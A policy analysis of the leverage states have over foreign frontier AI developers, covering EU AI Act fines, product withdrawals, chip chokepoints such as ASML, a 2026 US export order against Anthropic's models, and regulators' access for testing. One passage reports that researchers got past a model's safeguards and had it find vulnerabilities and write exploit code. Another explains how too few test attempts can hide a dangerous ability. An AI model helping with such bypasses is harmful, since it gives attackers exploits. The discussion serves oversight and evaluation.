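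The developer can also stay in the market and break the rule. The AI Act's maximum fine, 3 percent of worldwide turnover, would be $2.04 billion in this example. The law counts turnover in the preceding financial year, so the maximum for a fast-growing company would be lower.

The example company would pay even the maximum fine rather than leave the large market, because the fine is only 30 percent of its yearly profit there. It might also prefer risking a fine to complying. If it expects a one-in-four chance each year of the maximum fine, the expected cost is $510 million, less than the $594 million cost of compliance. To get the company to comply, the regulator would have to make a fine more likely or threaten to recall the model. The Commission can now recall models, according to the *Overview of the Code of Practice*.

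A small state gains little from copying the EU's ceiling on fines. A fine of $2.04 billion is six times what the example company earns in the small market in a year, so the company would leave the market rather than risk one. The fine would matter mainly for breaches the company had already committed, and only if the state could collect the money.

One year's figures can understate or overstate a state's hold over a developer. A developer may accept losses in a small country if it expects rapid growth there. It may also refuse a request that would cost little to meet because it fears that other governments will make the same one, which in effect raises S.

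### What developers have done

Companies have withheld AI products from Europe several times, usually for months rather than permanently. In May 2023 Google opened its Bard chatbot in about 180 countries and territories, none of them in the EU. Ireland's data-protection authority said in June that Google had not yet shown it an assessment of the privacy risks. Google launched Bard in the EU on 13 July, after giving users more information and more control over their data.

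Meta postponed the launch of its assistant, Meta AI, in the EU in June 2024, after the Irish authority asked it to delay training on Europeans' public posts. The assistant launched there in March 2025, at first with text chat only. In July 2024 Meta also said it would withhold its upcoming multimodal models, which process images as well as text, from the EU, blaming the unpredictability of European regulation. When it released them that September as part of Llama 3.2, the licence gave no rights over them to people living in the EU or companies based there. The Llama 4 licence, released in April 2025, contained the same exclusion.

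In June 2024 Apple said it would hold back Apple Intelligence, its set of AI features, in the EU because the Digital Markets Act, a competition law, might force it to open its devices to competitors in ways that endangered privacy. European iPhones got most of the features in spring 2025. In September 2025 Apple used a similar argument to withhold live translation through AirPods in the EU, but it released the feature there that December. A feature for controlling an iPhone from a Mac, which Apple had also held back in June 2024, was still missing in the EU more than a year later.

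The companies' differing incentives help to explain why some products were kept out of Europe longer than others. Google wanted European users for its ChatGPT competitor and could meet the regulator's demands by adding notices and settings. Meta gave its Llama models away, so it lost no direct sales by excluding Europeans. Apple could leave out one feature and still sell its phones there. A state has a weak hold over a company that can withdraw the regulated product and keep the rest of its business in that market.

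In its dispute with Italy, OpenAI changed ChatGPT's features for particular countries. It withdrew ChatGPT from Italy at the end of March 2023, after the data-protection authority ordered it to stop processing Italians' data. ChatGPT returned on 28 April with an age check for new Italian users and a form that let people across the EU object to the use of their data in training. A few days earlier, OpenAI had given users everywhere a setting to keep their conversations out of training. This worldwide change may have been a small Brussels effect, though OpenAI said it had planned the setting before the Italian order.

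The clearer cases of companies applying EU rules worldwide involve older technology. Crum notes that Apple and Google applied the standards of the EU's data-protection law across their global markets. There is less evidence that the AI Act has had this effect. *Is the EU AI Act reviving the Brussels Effect?* (2026), an opinion article in The Brussels Times, warns against judging the Act by how many companies mention it in their policies, since a mention doesn't show that anyone is better protected.

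The disputes with Google, Meta, Apple and OpenAI show that companies will delay a launch or change a product's features to satisfy regulators in a large market. None of these disputes began with the AI Act's rules for frontier models, and none shows a company retraining a frontier model because a foreign regulator objected to its dangerous abilities.

### When the state needs the model

A state that shuts out a model harms its own users as well as the developer. This harm plays little part in Bradford's theory, because a country that turns away one company's cosmetics can usually buy another's. But the best AI model may have no equal, and hospitals and ministries may have built their software around it by the time a dispute arises.

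In the earlier example of a market with 20 percent of revenue, businesses pay $13.6 billion a year for the model. Suppose they would pay up to $30 billion rather than do without it. If the state excludes the model and there is no replacement, businesses lose the difference of $16.4 billion, while the developer loses $6.8 billion, so the developer can guess that the government will back down. If a rival's model gives businesses nine-tenths of the same benefit, they lose only about $1.6 billion, and the threat of exclusion is much easier to believe. The developer also loses more when there is a rival, because customers who switch may never come back.

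Excluding a model from a national market works least well against cyberattacks, which may be the danger governments fear most. Banning a model that can break into computer networks won't stop criminals abroad from using it, but it would prevent local engineers from using it to find and repair weaknesses first.

A substitute model helps only if it does the work well enough and is safer with respect to the risk that concerns the state. Replacing a closed American model with an open-weight Chinese one may cost little and still leave the state worse off if anyone can remove the new model's safeguards. A government can improve its position before any dispute begins by requiring ministries to buy software that works with at least two developers' models, and by testing the switch between them. This would cost money every year, but it would let the government suspend one supplier without shutting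 down its own services.

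## Does a place in the chip supply chain give a state a say in how models are built?

The Netherlands has about 18 million people, too few for an American developer to change its model to keep them as customers. Yet every leading AI chip depends on machines that only the Dutch firm ASML can make. A stage of a supply chain is a chokepoint when so few suppliers control it that one of them can stop the rest of the chain. Japan, Germany, Taiwan and South Korea also have chokepoints in AI chip production.

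ASML's being Dutch doesn't mean that the Dutch government could order OpenAI to test its models or go without chips. ASML sells its machines to chipmakers, which make processors for designers such as Nvidia. Nvidia's customers put those processors in data centres, where OpenAI trains its models. If ASML stopped selling, OpenAI would feel the effects late, along with its competitors and every smartphone maker.

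### From the lithography machine to the data centre

The shares below are approximate figures for 2025. The replacement times are rougher estimates based on how long the existing machines and plants took to build, because nobody has yet had to replace these suppliers.

| Stage | Main suppliers and share | Time to replace | State with legal control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most advanced lithography machines | ASML, all of them | Ten years or more | Netherlands |
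| Mirrors and lasers for those machines | Zeiss and Trumpf, all of them | Ten years or more | Germany |
| Photoresists (light-sensitive coatings) | Japanese companies, 90% | One to five years | Japan |
| Fabrication of the most advanced chips | TSMC, 90% | Five years or more | Taiwan |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix and Samsung, 80% | Two to four years | South Korea |
| Gallium and refined rare earths | Chinese companies, 99% and 90% | Several years | China |
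| Data centres and their power, outside the US and China | Many operators, 10% of frontier computing power | One to three years | Each host state |

Lithography machines use light to print chip patterns onto silicon. Chatham House notes that only ASML makes machines that use extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, which prints the finest patterns. The Japanese firms Nikon and Canon compete with ASML only in older deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines. ASML depends on German mirrors and lasers, but goods usually move between EU countries without an export licence, so the German government has less control over ASML than the table suggests.

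EUV machines run for decades, so a refusal to sell new ones takes effect slowly. If the world's stock of them were due to grow by 20 percent a year and ASML stopped selling, chipmakers would have 17 percent less capacity than planned after one year and 31 percent less after two. A developer in the middle of a training run would not be affected. A refusal to repair the machines would take effect sooner, and so would a Japanese refusal to sell photoresist, which keeps for only months.

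The Taiwanese company TSMC makes the chips that Nvidia and others design. It has started producing advanced chips in Arizona, which makes American customers less dependent on Taiwan. Taiwan also relies on the United States for its defence, so it is unlikely to threaten to withhold chips from American developers.

High-bandwidth memory sits beside the processor and holds the model's weights while the model trains or answers questions. According to CSIS's *New Momentum, Old Problems*, the speed of data transfer between the two typically limits how large a model can be and how fast it responds. Micron, an American firm, makes most of the high-bandwidth memory that South Korea's two companies don't.

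China controls the minerals and builds frontier AI itself, so the minerals give little leverage to states that don't build it. A state that hosts data centres deals with the developer much more directly than ASML does, and can set conditions for a particular customer. But many countries can offer electricity and land, so the host is also the easiest supplier in the table to replace.

### What a host of data centres can demand

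An exporting state can refuse to supply a good. A state that hosts data centres can also set conditions on what companies do there, since it licenses the buildings and their power supply. It could make operators check who their customers are, or report anyone who rents enough computing power to train a frontier model.

Operators could meet such a duty without seeing a customer's data or code. A customer that rents 100,000 processors, each capable of 10¹⁵ operations a second, and uses 40 percent of that capacity performs 4 × 10¹⁹ operations a second. At that rate, it would reach California's threshold of 10²⁶ operations in 29 days. The operator's bills would show this, although they might not show whether the customer was training a new model or running an old one. They also would not show what the model could do, so the host would still need a right to test it.

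The United Arab Emirates has one of the largest data-center projects. In May 2025 it and the United States announced a five-gigawatt campus in Abu Dhabi, which the Emirati company G42 is building for American firms. OpenAI's part is called Stargate UAE. The UAE agreed to align its national-security rules with American ones and to keep American chips from reaching others without permission. That November the US Commerce Department allowed G42 to buy chips equivalent to up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 processors if it met security and reporting requirements.

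The UAE therefore has to satisfy Washington about who uses the chips. The terms the two governments announced in 2025 don't give Emirati officials a right to inspect or test American models. The UAE could still write such a right into its own licences, but OpenAI could respond by training in Texas and using Abu Dhabi only to serve customers. The United States could also refuse the next shipment of chips. Chatham House argues that the UAE used its money, energy and location to win substantial concessions, but the concessions it describes are investment and access to advanced models.

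Malaysia's main rule for AI chips also concerns where they go. Since July 2025, companies have needed a permit to export high-performance AI chips of American origin from Malaysia or ship them through the country. The government introduced the rule after American complaints about chips reaching China.

Washington has since shown more interest in selling to such hosts. Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year in Review and 2026 Mid-Year Update* (2026) describes a policy of exporting American hardware, models and standards as a package to any country that joins an American "AI alliance". A country that accepts the package is less able to add its own conditions.

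### How US law controls goods made in other countries

States normally license exports from their own territory. Under the foreign direct product rule, the United States also requires licenses for some goods that foreign companies make abroad and sell to other foreign companies. *Out of Control*, a comment in the *Chicago Journal of International Law*, dates the rule to 1959.

There are now several versions for different goods and targets. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign-Direct Product Rules* (2022) brought them together in one part of the US export regulations. The Bureau, which belongs to the Commerce Department, applies them roughly as follows:

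1. It asks whether the product has the necessary link to American technology. The product may come directly from certain American technology or software. It may also come from a plant, or a major piece of equipment in a plant, that someone built with such technology.
2. It checks whether the product is of a type that the rule covers, such as an advanced chip or a chipmaking machine.
3. It checks the destination and the companies involved. Some versions cover whole countries, while others cover companies on the Entity List, a US list of foreign organisations subject to export restrictions.
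4. If the product meets all the tests, the seller needs an American licence, even if the product never enters the United States.

For example, a plant in Taiwan might make AI processors for a customer in China, etching the silicon with a machine from Applied Materials, a Californian company. The machine gives the processors the necessary link to American technology, and they are advanced chips bound for China, so the Taiwanese company must get a licence from the US Commerce Department before shipping them. If it ships without one, the United States can fine it or cut off its supply of machines, spare parts and design software. Nearly every advanced chip plant uses American equipment, so the rule gives Washington a claim over nearly every advanced chip.

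According to the Export Compliance Training Institute's *Understanding the Foreign Direct Product Rule*, the Bureau of Industry and Security first aimed the modern version of the rule at the Chinese company Huawei, then extended it in 2022 to other Chinese organisations and to Russia and Belarus. In December 2024 the Bureau's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* extended the rule to chipmaking equipment and tightened controls on high-bandwidth memory. It exempted equipment exported from the Netherlands and Japan, which had adopted their own controls. *Out of Control* concludes that the rule is increasingly at odds with international law, but that companies are unlikely to challenge it in court, or to win if they do.

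The rule allows the United States to block a sale but not to order one. If the Dutch government refused to let ASML send a machine to TSMC, an American licence could not override the refusal. But ASML makes the light sources for its EUV machines in San Diego, so the United States could block their export. Either government can therefore halt the supply of these machines, and the other cannot restart it alone.

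### Dutch export licences under American pressure

The Dutch government has used its control over ASML mainly to restrict sales to China, at Washington's request. According to The Star's *Dutch government retakes export control over two ASML tools from US* (2024), the government has never allowed ASML to ship EUV machines there, and in September 2023 it began requiring licences for the better DUV machines as well. A month later the United States restricted two older DUV models on its own authority, because they contained some American parts. ASML then faced separate licensing requirements in the two countries until the Dutch took over licensing for those models in September 2024.

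In April 2024, Fortune's *US widens chip controls, leans on Netherlands to stop fixing chipmaking machines* (2024) reported that the United States was also pressing the Dutch to stop companies from servicing equipment already sold to China.

The MATCH Act, a bill introduced in Congress in April 2026, would replace such requests with a 150-day deadline for allies to match American restrictions on chipmaking equipment, according to Stanciuc's *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable* (2026). If they didn't, the Commerce Department would have to apply American controls to their equipment. Tom's Hardware's *US secures Netherlands for Pax Silica alliance in key win* (2026) explains that companies that disobeyed could lose American components, software or customers. The Netherlands joined Pax Silica, an American-led alliance on chip supply chains, while lobbying against the bill.

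The Dutch trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, has criticised the MATCH Act, a US bill to curb ASML's sales, saying the Netherlands "will not be dictated to" (Quell, 2026, *Trade minister hits out at US bill to curb ASML sales*). The bill's supporters want to attach it to the annual defence bill, which Congress was due to take up in December. The Dutch parliament warned American lawmakers in a letter that the restrictions could undermine the technological lead they want to protect (The Hague Insider, 2026, *Dutch parliament sends letter urging US Congress to rethink MATCH Act*). A few days later, Prime Minister Rob Jetten announced a direct appeal to Congress (The Hague Insider, 2026, *Dutch Prime Minister Jetten takes fight over MATCH Act and ASML*).

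ASML has a lot of money at stake in China. CSIS puts the country's share of the company's 2025 revenue at 27 percent, while Stanciuc puts it at nearly a third. ASML expects the share to fall to about 20 percent in 2026. Strong demand for AI chips has helped offset the loss, and Quell reports record sales of €11.7 billion in the third quarter of 2026.

### Nexperia

The dispute over Nexperia, a Dutch chipmaker owned by the Chinese company Wingtech, is the clearest recent example of what can happen when a European government takes control of a supplier whose factories are elsewhere. Nexperia makes simple, cheap chips for cars and household electronics rather than AI processors.

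The United States put Wingtech on the Entity List in December 2024, according to Baker McKenzie's *Dutch government uses rare emergency powers to intervene in Chinese-owned Nexperia* (2025). In September 2025 it extended the restrictions to companies at least 50 percent owned by listed firms, which included Nexperia. On 30 September the Dutch economics minister used the Goods Availability Act, which no minister had invoked since 1952, to gain the power to block or reverse Nexperia's decisions. The Government of the Netherlands' *Update on invoking Goods Availability Act (Wbg), 6th of November 2025* (2025) says the minister acted because the chief executive had improperly transferred assets and technology to a foreign entity. CSIS attributes the decision partly to American pressure. Both explanations may be right, since the Dutch government also wanted Nexperia exempted from the new American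 rule.

China responded within days, halting exports of Nexperia's finished products on 4 October, according to Daily Sabah's *Netherlands suspends control of Chinese-owned chipmaker Nexperia*. About 70 percent of the company's shipments had come from a plant in Dongguan, in southern China. CSIS reports widespread disruption, including shutdowns at Honda's factories in Mexico. China eased the ban after a trade agreement with the United States, and the Dutch suspended their order in November.

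That did not return control of Nexperia to Wingtech, because an Amsterdam court had separately suspended the chief executive and placed Wingtech's voting rights under independent administration. According to Yicai Global's *China's Wingtech Plunges as Dutch Court Imposes Fresh Curbs* (2026), a court in Dongguan, China, froze about $315 million of assets belonging to Nexperia and an affiliated equipment maker. In November 2026 the Amsterdam court forbade Wingtech to obstruct Nexperia's business, with penalties of up to €300 million. Wingtech's revenue had fallen by 93 percent in the first nine months of the year.

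Meanwhile Nexperia's Chinese arm found other sources for the silicon wafers it used to get from Europe. Yicai Global's *Chipmaker Nexperia Has Rebuilt Supply Chain in China Despite Control Dispute* (2026) reports that the arm began looking in the last quarter of 2025 and has since resumed work at the Dongguan plant. *Nexperia takes Wingtech to court over alleged rival chip supply chain* (Li, 2026) reports that Nexperia is seeking $2 billion in damages from Wingtech and others for allegedly building a competing supply chain.

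Dutch courts and ministers could decide who ran Nexperia, but they could not make a factory in Dongguan ship its chips. ASML is less exposed, because it assembles its most advanced machines in the Netherlands and nobody else can make them. It still needs foreign parts and materials, so the Dutch government would have to expect retaliation against those supplies if it restricted ASML's exports for reasons of its own.

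### The memory shortage of 2026

Memory chips became scarce in 2026 because of demand, not a government's decision. CSIS reports that prices rose by about 90 percent in the first quarter, and cites a forecast that data centres would account for 70 percent of the year's demand. The largest cloud companies signed long-term contracts that guaranteed them priority, and buyers without such contracts had to compete for the remaining supply.

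A memory shortage strengthens South Korea's position, since a developer that loses its supply can't quickly buy elsewhere. But if the government made Samsung and SK Hynix break their contracts, the companies would owe compensation and their customers would turn to Micron when it had capacity. South Korea is also exposed to American decisions. In 2025 the United States withdrew the two companies' standing permission to send American equipment to their plants in China and replaced it with yearly approvals.

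The shortage also makes it more damaging to use other chokepoints. China's main memory makers, CXMT and YMTC, rely on ASML's machines. CSIS warns that if ASML stopped supplying or servicing the machines, memory prices would rise further for everyone, including the American companies that build data centres.

### Safety as a condition of supply

In these disputes, no supplier's government asked AI developers to test their models or train them differently. In the Tweede Kamer's *Vragen van het lid Hoogeveen (JA21)* (2026), a set of written answers to the Dutch parliament, Sjoerdsma described the Dutch restrictions as measures against the spread of weapons and unwanted uses of the technology.

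A safety condition would first need a legal basis. EU law lets a member state add its own export controls for public security or human rights, as the Dutch did for DUV machines in 2023. CSIS therefore seems too strict in arguing that the Netherlands and Japan cannot restrict goods outside the Wassenaar Arrangement, an international agreement on exports with military uses. A government could argue that a model capable of attacking power grids threatens public security. It would find it harder to justify refusing a machine to TSMC on that ground, because TSMC doesn't train frontier models. Sjoerdsma also stressed in the answers that the Netherlands judges each licence application on its merits and that export control is not an export ban.

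The condition would have to pass through several contracts. ASML would require TSMC to sell only to chip designers that required data-centre owners to get test results from developers. The method has some precedent, since the American rules already make chip sellers check who will use their products. But a data-centre owner can more easily check where a chip is than judge whether a developer tested a model well. TSMC would also have little reason to enforce the condition strictly against its best customers.

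### Will a place in the supply chain become more valuable?

Leicht thinks industrial chokepoints can become lasting assets as AI advances. In an interview with Reed (2026), Leicht argued that if AI designs new medicines, someone must still test and manufacture them, and that the same applies to robots and military equipment. European countries, Japan and South Korea are good at this work. If AI makes research cheap and plentiful, the physical steps that remain slow become more valuable, and the countries that control them have something the United States needs.

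The 2026 memory shortage and ASML's record sales support the first part of that argument, at least for chips. The second part is less certain, because a valuable chokepoint also gives others more reason to replace it. Leicht accepts that the United States would want to rebuild its own industry and would keep more leverage than its allies. Chatham House warns that nobody knows which companies will hold positions like those of ASML and TSMC in the 2030s. It recommends that a country invest in only one or two specialities and screen foreign takeovers, and cites the UK, which allowed Google to buy DeepMind in 2014, as a cautionary example.

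Customers can find or build replacements for some supplies much faster than for others. When Japan tightened controls on photoresist and two other chemicals for South Korea in 2019, Korean companies developed other sources, and Japan lifted the controls four years later. Lithography machines are much harder to replace. In December 2025 China began requiring its chip plants to buy at least half of their equipment from domestic makers, yet CSIS estimates that Chinese lithography machines meet only about 1 percent of the country's needs. ASML's finance chief says export limits make Chinese competitors develop their own machines faster. He has an interest in saying so, but the argument is plausible. It would apply equally to American companies if the Dutch began restricting sales to them.

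Lost revenue would be a much larger problem in a dispute with American developers than it has been with China. If China accounts for 20 percent of ASML's sales, the other 80 percent comes mostly from chipmakers whose customers include those developers. At the rate of the third quarter of 2026, that 80 percent is worth more than €9 billion a quarter. The United States could also impose tariffs or withhold weapons or intelligence, which European governments may value more than ASML's profits.

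A threat to stop exports is therefore more believable as a reply to an attack than as a way to obtain a safety report. A government might accept such losses if Washington cut its hospitals and banks off from the models they use, as the June 2026 order briefly did, but it would be very unlikely to accept them because a developer had tested a model badly. A request is more likely to succeed as part of a deal that both sides want. Chatham House suggests that states offer developers specialised capabilities in exchange for guaranteed access to advanced models. A government negotiating such a contract could also ask for its experts to test each model before release, which would be a much smaller burden on the developer than losing the deal.

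## What can producing states and developers do in return?

A government that presses a foreign developer for test results may lose access to the model. The developer can withhold the model, and its own government can order it to do so. In June 2026 the United States cut off users in every other country, although no foreign regulator had provoked it.

### Eighteen days without Fable 5 and Mythos 5

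On 9 June Anthropic released two versions of the same model. Fable 5 was for the general public and had strong safeguards against hacking requests. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and only vetted members of Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for defensive cybersecurity, could use it.

At 5:21 pm Washington time on 12 June, Anthropic received an order from the US Commerce Department to stop all foreign nationals from using either version, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The order applied even to foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic had roughly 90 minutes to comply, according to *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Spencer Fane. It couldn't check its users' nationality that quickly, so it disabled both models for everyone. Its other models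 stayed available.

The order was an "is-informed" letter, which the department's Bureau of Industry and Security uses to tell one company that it needs a licence for particular exports. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal grounds in the letter. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security, and the export regulations allow the bureau to require a licence if there is an unacceptable risk that a product will reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia.

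Both grounds were open to challenge. According to Mayer Brown, the department had never before treated an AI model itself as controlled technology. In advisory opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014, it had also said that using software remotely, without receiving the code, is not an export. A bill then before Congress would have given the department power over remote access, which suggests that it did not already have that power. A customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order, but a lawsuit does little for a foreign hospital or bank that loses access to its model within two hours.

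The reason for the order was also in dispute. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might get hold of the models, according to Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*. The government had also learned of a report by Amazon researchers who found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. They prompted the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the vulnerability.

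Anthropic reported in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that weaker models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, found the same vulnerabilities when given the same tasks. Every model it tested could write the same demonstration. Anthropic had an interest in that result, but more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts also asked the government to lift the restrictions. The administration maintained that Anthropic had not taken Amazon's concerns seriously. The two sides were already in conflict over military use of Claude, and Kahn's *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (2026) reports that some observers saw the order as punishment.

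Lutnick relaxed the order in two steps. On 26 June he allowed a list of approved organisations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign employees to use Mythos 5 again. He reserved the right to change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). On 30 June he withdrew the controls on both models, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. Although the controls had ended, Mythos 5 came back only for a set of American organisations, and foreign members of Project Glasswing had to wait while Anthropic continued to discuss its international partners with the government.

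In return, Anthropic promised to look for security risks and deal with them, to work with the government on standards for current and future releases, and to report malicious activity. The department can reimpose the controls if Anthropic breaks these commitments or "should circumstances change". Spencer Fane notes that the withdrawal letter sets no criteria for reimposing the controls and gives the company no right to a hearing or an appeal.

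Anthropic also trained a new filter that blocks the technique in the Amazon report more than 99 percent of the time, but stops harmless coding requests more often. The filter applied to all Fable 5 users, so in eighteen days the US government had brought about a worldwide change in a frontier model's safeguards against a dangerous ability. European regulators got nothing comparable in their disputes over Bard, Meta AI and ChatGPT.

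### Was it a "kill switch"?

Thomas Regnier, a spokesman for the European Commission, said that US export controls "should not be discriminatory against partners" (Bertuzzi, 2026, *US export controls on Anthropic 'should not be discriminatory,' EU Commission warns*). Henna Virkkunen, who leads the Commission's digital policy, said Europe was an economic opportunity, not a security risk. The British government asked for an exemption and was told there was "zero chance" of one (TNW, 2026, *Brussels held talks with Washington over Anthropic access after Fable 5 ban*).

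French politicians used the order to argue for European AI. IAPP's *The Anthropic episode* quotes Bruno Retailleau, on the right, warning that a country dependent on others for technology can be unplugged overnight, and Jean-Luc Mélenchon, on the left, speaking of a digital colony. Some European lawmakers called the American power a "kill switch".

The phrase exaggerates what happened in June. Americans lost the models too, Anthropic's older models kept working, and the order lasted less than three weeks. But cutting off Americans probably helped to end the order, because Anthropic's American customers had as much reason to complain as its European ones. If developers learn to verify nationality, a future order could exclude only foreigners, and Washington would face less pressure to withdraw it.

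IAPP's article also criticises the order for sorting people by nationality instead of by the threat they pose. The order covered a French security researcher but not an American criminal. Allies therefore had no way to qualify for access by showing that they could keep the model secure.

### Five months of negotiation over Mythos

European officials had been trying to test Mythos since April, when Anthropic announced that an early version was unusually good at hacking. The company gave that version to a small group of mainly American companies and government agencies so that they could repair their software first. Britain's AI Security Institute also tested it. By 11 May the European Commission had met with Anthropic four or five times and still had no access, according to *Anthropic shuts the EU out of its most advanced cyber AI model* (Schaefer, 2026).

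Anthropic may not have been free to agree. Schaefer reports that the White House opposed giving the model to more organisations, citing security concerns. Harry Law, a Cambridge researcher quoted in the article, offered another explanation: the British institute had a proven record, while the EU's AI Office was "an unknown quantity".

OpenAI did the opposite in the same week, offering a cybersecurity version of ChatGPT 5.5 to the AI Office, European governments and businesses, with briefings from its engineers. Competition can therefore help a regulator, since a developer gains goodwill by offering what its rival has refused, but the regulator still doesn't learn what the rival's model can do. LaCasse's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model* also quotes Regnier as warning that the Commission would secure access to Anthropic's Mythos, if needed, once its enforcement powers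 began in August.

Anthropic changed its position after a meeting in San Francisco on 29 May. It invited the Commission to arrange access for ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, but the EU first had to set up a secure way to use the model, according to Digital Watch's *Anthropic offers ENISA access to advanced AI security model*. The American order came two weeks later. TNW listed ENISA among the organisations the order cut off, but the agency seems not to have had access yet. The Commission said on 1 July that the offer had not led to "effective access", according to MLex's *EU to 'intensify' Anthropic discussions over Claude Mythos access* (2026).

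ENISA began testing Mythos 5 in September, for defensive purposes only. By then Anthropic had released Mythos 5.1, which the agency did not receive, as Techzine's *EU cybersecurity agency gains access to Mythos 5 after a 3-month delay* reports. Newman (2026) reports in *Anthropic gives EU cybersecurity agency access to Mythos 5 AI model* that OpenAI had meanwhile given ENISA its latest model, GPT-6 Astra. By early December, neither Anthropic nor the Commission appeared to have announced access to a later version of Mythos. The Commission's own secure testing platform was due by the end of the year.

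A good record did not guarantee the British institute access either. TNW's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports* describes the first known case of a developer withholding a major model from the institute before launch, though comparable American organisations received it. Anthropic gave no public explanation. Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute expects more such cases, because Washington treats its lead in AI as a security asset and may see foreign testing as an attempt to govern American technology from abroad. OpenAI had let the institute test GPT-6 Astra only days earlier, so there is still little evidence of a general policy. But the Anthropic case does show that developers can end voluntary access without notice or a stated reason.

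### Why a supervisor needs to run the model

A regulator that only reads a developer's report depends on the developer's choice of tests as well as its honesty. In *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, Martino Lena (2026) argues that developers decide what "safe" means, what counts as a conclusive evaluation and when to stop testing, and that nobody requires them to disclose that these are choices.

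Stopping tests too early can hide a dangerous ability. Suppose a model succeeds at a certain cyberattack in one attempt out of 20. A developer that runs ten attempts has a 60 percent chance of seeing no success, and it can truthfully report that the model failed every time. A regulator that ran 100 attempts would have less than a 1 percent chance of missing the ability. Without access to the model, the regulator can ask for more attempts, but it may not know which tools the developer gave the model or whether a different prompt would have worked.

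Britain's early access to Mythos produced evidence of this kind. The AI Security Institute found that the April version was the first model to complete a simulated 32-step network attack, succeeding in three of ten attempts. The institute also explained that its tests lacked active monitoring and defenders who respond in real time, which future versions of the tests would add. It could therefore warn that Mythos endangered poorly secured systems without claiming that the model could break into well-defended ones.

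The dispute over Fable 5 would have been very hard for an outsider to judge. The US government considered the bypass a threat to national security, and Anthropic considered it routine defensive work. The American testing body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), was able to run the model with the old and the new safeguards, and Anthropic reports that CAISI found both extraordinarily strong. A European regulator with no access to the model could only have compared the two sides' statements.

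### American agencies see the model first

Ten days before the order to Anthropic, President Trump had signed Executive Order 14409, which gives American agencies a regular route to new models. Its text, in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), sets up the following process:

1. US agencies develop a classified test of how good AI models are at cyberattack and defence.
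2. The director of the National Security Agency, the American signals-intelligence service, decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models".
3. The developer may give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive it.
4. The developer and the government together choose the trusted partners who get the model early.

The process is voluntary, and the executive order bars using this part of it to create a mandatory licence. According to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026), an earlier draft reportedly set the period at 90 days, until companies lobbied against it. But the treatment of Anthropic gives developers good reason to cooperate. In late June, at the government's request, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners first, although its chief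 executive, Sam Altman, said the process was not "optimal".

Other governments have no guaranteed place in this sequence. The executive order doesn't exclude them from the trusted partners, but it doesn't mention allies. Forlini (2026) reports in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* that the administration has no plans to publish the framework it developed under the order. The capability thresholds and the list of partners are also undisclosed, according to Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026). A minister in Canada or Japan may therefore not know that a model has crossed the American threshold, or why.

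The table compares what governments can expect to learn about a model that its American developer intends to sell in Europe.

| Time | US agencies | European Commission | Government with no relevant law or agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer expects training to pass 10²⁵ operations | Nothing required by the executive order | Notice within two weeks | Nothing |
| Up to 30 days before trusted partners get the model | Access, if the developer agrees | No access required | Nothing |
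| Trusted partners get the model | A say in who they are | Access if the developer agrees | Nothing |
| Sale in the EU | Results of their own tests | Developer's report, with power to demand access | What the public can see |

The Commission may hear of the model first, but American agencies can be using it while the Commission has little more than a notification. Those agencies may also see more of what the model can do. In May 2026 CAISI signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI under which developers may supply models with reduced safeguards or none, and evaluators can work in classified settings, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing*. An ally might later receive a conclusion from these tests without the evidence.

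The American process concerns cyber abilities, so a government worried about biological weapons would need another source. Chatham House also points out that checks immediately before release do not control or slow development.

### Trade retaliation

The United States can also respond to a rule on American technology by making the other country's exports more expensive. In December 2025 the Office of the US Trade Representative accused the EU of harassing American service companies with discriminatory lawsuits, taxes, fines and directives. It named European companies that do business freely in the United States, including SAP, Spotify and Mistral, and threatened fees or restrictions on foreign services. It said it would respond similarly to other countries that followed the EU's strategy. The Trade Representative made another threat in July 2026.

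The main US legal tool is Section 301 of the Trade Act of 1974. The Trade Representative opens an investigation, on its own initiative or at a company's request, and requests talks with the foreign government. It then usually has a year to decide whether the foreign measure is unreasonable or discriminatory and burdens American commerce. If so, it may impose tariffs on goods or fees and restrictions on services. It must normally act if the measure violates a trade agreement, but it may also retaliate against a law that breaks no treaty.

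The retaliation can fall on industries other than technology. After France introduced a tax on large digital companies in 2019, the Trade Representative found that the tax discriminated against American firms and announced 25 percent duties on about $1.3 billion of French goods, including cosmetics and handbags. It suspended the duties before collecting any, and France kept the tax. A threat under Section 301 can therefore fail, at least against a large economy that expects a negotiated settlement.

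Tariffs can still cost more than a regulator could collect in fines. The EU exported about €530 billion of goods to the United States in 2024. If trade stayed the same, one extra percentage point of tariff on all of it would cost about €5.3 billion a year, more than twice the largest fine in the earlier example of a developer with $68 billion in revenue. Exporters such as carmakers and wine producers would share that cost with their American customers, so they may oppose their own government's efforts to enforce an AI law.

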